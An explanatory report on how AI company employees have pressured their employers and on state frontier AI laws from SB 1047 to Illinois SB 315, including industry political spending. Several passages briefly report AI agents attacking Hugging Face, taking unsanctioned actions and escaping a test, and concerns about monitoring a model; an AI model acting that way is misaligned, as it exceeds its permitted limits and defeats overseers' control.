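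Shares give employees a reason to keep quiet, because they lose any unvested shares if they quit and benefit from a high share price if they stay. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares that would have vested two months later, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Confidentiality agreements also prohibit staff from disclosing the details that would make a warning convincing.

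A company can also dismiss its critics. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) relayed Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner says he sent the board a memo about security after a major security incident, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

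A company can also carry on without the safety staff who leave. After the safety leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, the company set up a new safety committee under its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Meyer reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety staff had left within a few months. The company later disbanded the team that Brundage led. OpenAI kept releasing models throughout. Losing people who build its models probably hurts a company more than losing people who want to delay them.

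Less specialised staff have less leverage. Common Dreams reported that more than 1,000 Meta employees signed a petition against a programme that tracked staff to collect data for AI tools. Meta was laying people off at the time, and it spared those who volunteered for the team that would use the data.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify people and objects in drone footage. Google began working on it in 2017, and many of its employees found out early in 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". Around a thousand more signed later, and about a dozen people resigned.

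Google's managers first defended the work as non-offensive. In June they told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. That autumn it decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because that work might have conflicted with the principles.

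The Pentagon hired other contractors, including Palantir, so Maven continued without Google. Google later did other military work, and in 2024 it fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In February 2025 it dropped its promise about weapons and surveillance. A letter and a dozen resignations had changed Google's conduct for almost seven years, which is a substantial result, but they did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone footage. If staff persuade one frontier company to abandon a dangerous project, a rival may take it up.

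Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to explain such successes in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He surveyed six years of activism aimed at employers, governments and other AI researchers. He used two theories to analyse it, viewing AI researchers as an epistemic community (a network of experts whose shared knowledge and values give them authority with decision-makers) and as workers bargaining with an employer. He concluded that the researchers had succeeded because they had a coherent shared culture and because employers wanted more AI talent than they could find.

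Both conditions can disappear. When Google fired the protesters in 2024, technology companies had recently cut many thousands of jobs, and engineers had fewer other jobs to move to. Belfield's evidence comes from campaigns visible enough to study, so it may leave out petitions that managers quietly ignored.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They could legally replace him as chief executive because a nonprofit board controlled the company. In their public statement, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Meyer describes the board as focused on safety, and adds that Altman had previously rebuked one director, Helen Toner, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

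The directors gave the staff and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, almost no warning and little explanation. Microsoft offered to hire the staff, and within days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move there unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Altman returned after five days. Most of the old directors left, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes their replacements as more business-minded. Altman regained his seat on the board in March 2024.

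This is the clearest case of a bold move by insiders that backfired. The directors had wanted more control over Altman, but most of them lost their seats and the control they already had. They would probably have kept their seats if they had waited, though nobody knows whether they would have used them to make OpenAI safer.

The episode is weaker evidence of how staff would react to a warning of danger. Lawyers who reviewed it for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The employees also had money at stake. Platformer points out that their shares would be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI prospered as an ordinary start-up, and they were waiting for a chance to sell some at a high price. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had explained itself and had first won over senior researchers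 and Microsoft.

The OpenAI case also shows that staff leverage can serve either side. Employees had the power to overrule the board because their skills were scarce, and nearly all of them used it to bring Altman back. The safety researchers who might have preferred the board were too few to run the company alone.

### The right to warn

The next dispute at OpenAI was about whether former employees could criticise it. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, and that anyone who refused could lose vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, expecting to forfeit shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said the clause embarrassed him and he had not known about it. Within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

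On 4 June, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. The company will not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. Staff will have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
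3. Staff may discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and it created an anonymous hotline for staff, which partly met the second demand. Platformer found the accusations thin. In the accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. But Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might have prevented the signatories from saying more, which would have made it harder for them to show why staff should be free to disclose.

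The change to the exit agreements has been the most concrete gain. It came before the letter, so the credit belongs to Vox's reporting and to the people who refused to sign or supplied documents. California protected whistleblowers in a 2025 law on frontier AI. The letter's fourth demand was the most ambitious because it asked companies to tolerate some leaks. Arguments about who had shared what with whom returned at OpenAI two years later.

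### Letters on military use

Staff at Google and OpenAI protested about military work again in February 2026, in support of a competitor. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own executives to refuse the same demands. They accused the government of trying to split the companies by making each fear that the others would give in.

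OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Altman said the agreement protected the same two principles, but critics, including some of his staff, doubted that its wording did so. A few days later he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned. In April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work, but Google reportedly signed a classified agreement anyway.

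The letters therefore achieved much less than the Maven protest, even though AI researchers had become scarcer and better paid. A likely reason is that companies now risked more by refusing the military. In 2018 Google risked a small contract. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and other companies could see that they might face similar punishment if they refused.

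Anthropic's own researchers may have had more effect. According to Curi, they complicated the company's later attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which suggests that staff can make a deal harder to reach even when they can't set its terms.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short joint letter about AI systems that can do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. They warned that this could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

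The staff were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Stan (2026) explained in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they wanted the option to exist in case the technology got out of hand. Their request was much milder than the demand for an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter.

Stan counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the statement's website later listed 1,171. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and several of Anthropic's founders, among them its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Because so many executives signed, the statement was only partly a case of staff putting pressure on their employers, and much of the pressure was on Washington. Each company could also learn from the statement what researchers at the others thought. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now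 works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed to help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment. In September Amodei proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

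ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believed each company already has the responsibility, incentive and legal liability to train its models safely. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking other companies to do the same. Later that month he told NBC News that he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position.

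Zuckerberg's example is relevant but limited, because it concerns a product. Customers can punish a company for an agent that ignores their instructions, and a company can release one product late without lasting harm. The signatories were worried about research that customers never see, where a company that waits may fall behind for good.

The government did not immediately do what they asked. In early September, the Trump administration persuaded the other G20 countries to endorse guidelines for lighter AI regulation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Support for the statement also did not stop the companies from building. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher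 resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026).

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were trying to win the race because they trusted no one else to. He urged researchers at both companies to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

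His criticism was narrower than the headlines suggested. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, though he expected it would eventually have to cut corners. His resignation was therefore a warning about incentives and gave regulators no evidence of wrongdoing to act on.

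Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why this warning had spread so widely when many earlier ones had not. One possible answer is that the endorsements kept readers from dismissing Coxon as a lone dissenter. Another is that he gave up shares, which made it harder to call the warning a marketing stunt.

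Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, but Amodei published his proposal for a coordinated slowdown within days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that momentum for regulation had built after Coxon's warning. But before the warning, Amodei had been calling for compulsory government vetting of powerful models, and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Coxon probably drew attention to these ideas rather than originating them.

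Some readers were angry. The computer scientist Cal Newport (in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*) was more shocked by Hubinger's response than by the resignation, but he directed his anger at the company. Such anger could hurt Anthropic and perhaps make its staff more careful about what they post, while increasing support for the regulation that Coxon's supporters want.

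### A cancelled donation and two state bills

Some OpenAI researchers openly criticised Leading the Future, a political group that the company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding. Curi reported that by the end of September 2026 Brockman had abandoned a plan to give the group another $25 million. It is unclear whether the criticism changed his mind. The group had other wealthy backers, so it could carry on without the donation.

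OpenAI supported the transparency bill in Illinois and the auditing bill in California after employees, by their own account, had pushed it to stop resisting regulation. The staff used ordinary internal argument, backed by the knowledge that they could work elsewhere. OpenAI could still oppose the next bill, but it can't undo a law a state has already passed just by changing its position.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

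On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face that July. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

The two sides agree that the dismissals happened but disagree about almost everything else. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its rules on handling information, but it did not disclose what the violations were (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). In a public statement on 9 October, it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers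 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI had fired them. Korbak said a manager had told him orally that it was for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked its IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems easy to monitor, believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

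On 8 October they published a four-page letter. They denied leaking worries about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its commitment to place outside auditors within the company, and protect open discussion. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access.

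Neither account is complete enough to settle the matter. A company that holds dangerous technology has good reasons to enforce its rules on information, and staff can break those rules with good intentions. But OpenAI has published no evidence, and one of the three, Korbak, worked closely with the outside auditor that was examining the company. Even if every accusation is true, colleagues who don't know exactly which actions broke the rules may avoid talking to auditors at all. The researchers said that current employees were already afraid to speak up. If so, the dismissals have weakened staff pressure at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them.

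### Did staff cause the changes?

People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to political hostility towards AI and to scrutiny of safety incidents. Executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape the rules in their favour. OpenAI says it took its policy positions because it has seen how quickly its technology is advancing. Any of these reasons could have led to the same decisions without staff petitions.

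Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Huamani, however, wrote that the companies had announced pauses to some evaluations when they disclosed the incidents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack a week before the letter appeared, so the incidents explain at least some of the pauses better than the letter does.

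Members of Congress were also pressing OpenAI. Representative Casar's office sent the company an oversight letter that listed further unsanctioned actions by its models, including two that Britain's AI Security Institute had revealed on 4 August. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released another letter, citing reports that OpenAI had limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face attack. These questions gave OpenAI an obvious reason to support an auditing bill. Voters were also unhappy about electricity bills, data centres and jobs, and the midterm elections were weeks away.

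Meta is a rough comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic. It faced the same voters and the same prospect of regulation, and one of its AI systems had also escaped from a test. Several of its senior researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Yet Zuckerberg rejected coordination, while Altman and Amodei supported it. Outside pressure alone does not explain this difference. Stronger staff pressure at OpenAI and Anthropic might explain it, but so might the chief executives' own views. Amodei, for example, had founded his company because he was worried about safety.

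The cancelled donation is the change that staff most likely brought about, because the researchers had objected to that political group in particular. But Brockman may have cancelled it because he decided the group had become an embarrassment with voters. Staff probably influenced how far and how fast OpenAI moved on the state bills, though the incidents and the expected regulation made some movement likely anyway. The causes also reinforced one another. Marks cited the recent hacks when he endorsed Coxon's warning, and executives who had just seen their own models break out of a test had more reason to listen to him.

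Better evidence would have to come from the executives, such as internal messages from the weeks when OpenAI reconsidered the bills or a record of who had threatened to resign.

### The complaint from Washington

Staff influence has also annoyed people in government. Sources told Curi that policymakers are frustrated that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting the same proposal. One source close to the Trump administration said that OpenAI no longer led on policy because its researchers had "neutered" it. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had recently signed with the president.

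The complaint comes from an unnamed source who may have a motive for making it. The administration has resisted new limits on AI, so it would have disliked OpenAI's move towards regulation whatever its cause. There is also no sign yet that OpenAI has lost its access to the White House, which would be the third kind of backlash, where the target cuts off contact.

Still, the source is right that if a company's best researchers can overturn its commitments, anyone negotiating with its executives has to wonder whether an agreement will last. This matters to campaigners who want a slowdown, because a government or rival company would have to trust OpenAI to keep its side of the bargain. The effect would depend largely on what the researchers thought of the agreement. They could undermine a military contract by threatening to leave, but if they supported a slowdown, they could make it more dependable,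 since they would be among the first to notice a breach and could report it.

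## Cases of step-by-step AI legislation and the industry's response

The state bills that OpenAI supported in 2026, partly at its employees' urging, are part of a series that began in California in 2024. Legislators there tried to regulate frontier AI with one ambitious bill and failed. A year later they passed a narrower law, which New York and Illinois copied and in places strengthened. Mostly the same trade groups, companies and advocates fought over similar clauses each time, so each side's concessions are fairly easy to see.

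### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill that June, nobody knew of a model that large. The bill would have given developers four main duties:

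1. Before training a model, they would write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.
2. Before releasing it, they would assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
3. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.
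4. They would report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and hire independent auditors.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to identify any customer who might be training such a model. The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The committee's analysis nevertheless called the duties "the bare minimum that Californians should expect", because companies already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

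The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before most of the opposition had formed. By August, the opponents included a coalition of business groups, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, and AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California (CalChamber, 2024). OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024).

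Wiener made concessions. According to Bustamante, amendments made on 15 August in response to industry advice removed a proposed state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, according to The Verge's *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*. The trade groups still opposed the bill. A week after the amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix it. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9.

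Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that its rules applied whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

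His objection to the size threshold was probably not decisive, because a year later he signed a law with the same computing-power threshold. Early in the message, he pointed out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he may have worried about driving them away.

### A narrower law

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047 in *Fortune*. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as the first priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations.

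The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) describes its main provisions. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. They may not punish employees who report dangers to the authorities. Every three months or so, they must send the state a summary of any risks from models they use only internally.

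SB 53 omits the ban on releasing dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the new state board. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* noted. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, however much the model cost. The law requires a company to state what it will do about catastrophic risks and then do it, but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

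Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. Edwards (2025), in *California's newly signed AI law*, argued that it gave the big technology companies what they wanted, because it required them to disclose their safety practices but not to test anything. The Secure AI Project, one of the law's sponsors, had itself told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. A legal duty still adds something, because a company can abandon a voluntary practice whenever a competitor does.

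### Did the ambitious bill help the modest one?

SB 1047 drew opponents that SB 53 did not. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, opposed both bills, and would probably have opposed almost any bill on the subject. The ambition of SB 1047 had more effect on who else opposed it. The official list of SB 53's opponents contained eight business associations, but no professors and no individual AI company. Assembly votes against fell from 16 for SB 1047 to 7 for SB 53. OpenAI still argued for national rules instead of state ones, while Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025).

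SB 1047 probably also made the later bill easier to pass. Its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Some evidence supports them, though losing campaigns often make such claims. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he had to explain what he would accept instead, and he promised to keep working on the problem. His working group gave a former critic a leading role in writing the recommendations behind the next bill. Legislators who had voted for bans and large fines in 2024 would also have found it hard to call a duty to publish a safety plan extreme.

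AI models also became more capable between the two bills, and Congress still hadn't passed its own law, so Newsom might have signed a transparency law in 2025 even if nobody had written SB 1047. Backlash in the strict sense can be ruled out fairly confidently, at least in California, because the state had no frontier AI law before SB 1047 and had one a year after that bill's defeat.

### New York's ambitious bill meets California's modest law

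When New York's governor considered an ambitious AI bill, California's more modest SB 53 was already law. The New York legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have prevented companies from releasing unsafe models. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite that was nearly identical to SB 53. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

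Legislators regained some of their bill in negotiations. Companies must report incidents within the 72 hours the legislature had wanted, starting when they reasonably believe that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But the final version omits the ban on unsafe releases and a threshold based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that it also lacks the independent audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027.

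So California's SB 53, a weak law, helped New York's governor weaken a stronger bill. This is the best evidence in the sequence that modest laws can limit later ones. Yet New York ended up with a stricter reporting rule and a more powerful regulator than California, and it probably would not have if its legislators had started by copying SB 53. Alex Bores, one of the New York bill's two sponsors, said they had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step".

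### Audits in Illinois and California

Illinois took another step in 2026 with SB 315, which copies most of the California and New York rules and requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

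This time Anthropic and OpenAI were both in favour. An OpenAI representative told an Illinois committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. The trade groups remained opposed. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says their main argument was that no certified AI auditors or agreed auditing methods existed yet. That was a fair description, but the audits don't begin until January 2028, and few people will train as frontier AI auditors before anyone has to hire them.

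The audits will also be narrow, checking whether a company has followed its own safety plan but not whether the plan is any good. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything it had promised and still release something risky. As a next step, he wants outside evaluators to judge the models themselves.

That September, Newsom signed two California bills on auditing. SB 813 sets up voluntary assessments of AI models by independent organisations, while AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. Neither law requires frontier companies to be audited, but they may help create the auditors that companies will need in Illinois.

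| Bill | Ban on dangerous releases | Independent audits | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Yes | Compulsory | 72 hours | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | No | None | 15 days | $1 million | Law, 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, final version | No | None | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Law, 2025 |
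| Illinois SB 315 | No | Compulsory from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Law, 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Voluntary | None | None for developers | Law, 2026 |

Legislators removed audits from SB 53, but another state made them law within a year. The ban on dangerous releases, which would have restrained the companies most, has not come back. So far, the states have strengthened the checks on whether companies keep their promises, but companies still decide what to promise.

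### Why modest bills win votes from both parties

The nearly unanimous votes in Illinois fit a pattern that political scientists found in earlier AI laws. *How New Issues Become Polarized* combines a survey of 129 state legislators, taken in late 2021 and early 2022, with case studies of four laws passed between 2019 and 2022. In the survey, 65% of legislators thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ over methods, with formal government regulation appealing to 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less willing to expand the government's own expertise in AI.

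The case studies suggest how a bill can lose Republican votes. In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill on the software courts use to decide who should stay in jail before trial. It originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement but kept a rule letting the public inspect how the software worked, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry had promoted the bill because the software threatened its business.

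In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans opposed an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of AI, which also concerned racial discrimination, passed on a party-line vote. But a year later, some of its opponents voted to restrict facial recognition in schools and policing, after six academics testified for the restrictions.

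The researchers suspect that agreement on mild rules is partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a disclosure rule as a first step, while Republicans may accept it to avoid anything stronger. If so, the next bill would have less support than the votes for the early one suggest.

That is a serious problem for incremental legislation, though the study can't show how common it is. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, all before ChatGPT's release, and the case studies exclude bills that failed. The Illinois vote in 2026 is mild evidence against the worry, because House Republicans voted for a compulsory audit, which is a stronger measure than disclosure. But they may not have seen an audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own promises as government regulation. A bill that let officials block the release of a model would be a better test.

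### The industry organises

Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, their $100 million political network, in August 2025, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act were awaiting decisions. It consists of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says the network is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Fairshake built up a large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted to regulate the industry, and gave money to friendly candidates in both parties. Such a group can influence politicians even in races it never enters, because they know what it might spend against them.

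Supporters of regulation formed a rival network, Public First, a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections. This funding gives safety advocates some protection against the industry's money, but it also helps opponents present safety laws as a way for one AI company to gain a commercial advantage over another.

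The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in New York City. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, a former aide to the retiring congressman. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, but legislators in other states might also conclude that if they sponsor an AI bill, well-funded opponents will spend heavily against them.

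This is counter-mobilisation, and its targets included lawful, fairly modest bills. Blockades had hardly begun, so Brockman and his fellow donors weren't responding to them. But they may have been responding to the prospect of regulation in general more than to any particular bill, and more laws passed after they had organised. It is hard to say whether the RAISE Act would have been stronger without them, because trade groups were already lobbying Hochul.

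Some of the pressure fell directly on advocacy groups. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home that August, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk was a funder.

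OpenAI had some legal reason to ask about funding, but Calvin's messages with legislators are harder to connect to the lawsuit. Answering such a demand can take a small organisation a lot of time and money. The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, and they brought OpenAI embarrassing publicity.

### The push for federal override

A company that dislikes state laws can also ask the federal government to override them, which is known as pre-emption. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. His later policy framework called for overriding state laws, including those that regulate AI development. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*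 (2026) says the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. Congress would have to pass a statute, or the administration would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* expected the order itself to face legal challenges. New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws anyway. The three states make up about 40% of the American AI market by their legislators' estimate, so a developer can't easily avoid them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that their similar laws already amount to a national standard in practice.

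Having similar laws in three large states weakens one of the industry's reasons for wanting a federal override, since companies no longer face three very different sets of rules. But it may also give companies that dislike the rules more to gain from a weak federal law that replaces them all, because these laws together restrict a company more than one law in a small state would. New York's law lets companies follow a federal reporting rule instead, but only if that rule is at least about as strict.

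### The 2026 midterms

By the general election, the AI groups had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, although its network still had $34 million available at its last report. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and the prospect of losing their jobs to AI.

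Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future and its allies did badly. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races that had results by the next morning and in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money. Their side lost nine. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, but these totals reflect cryptocurrency spending more than AI spending. White (2026) attributed $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency in a longer analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, including the money spent on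 its largest loss, a Senate race in Ohio.

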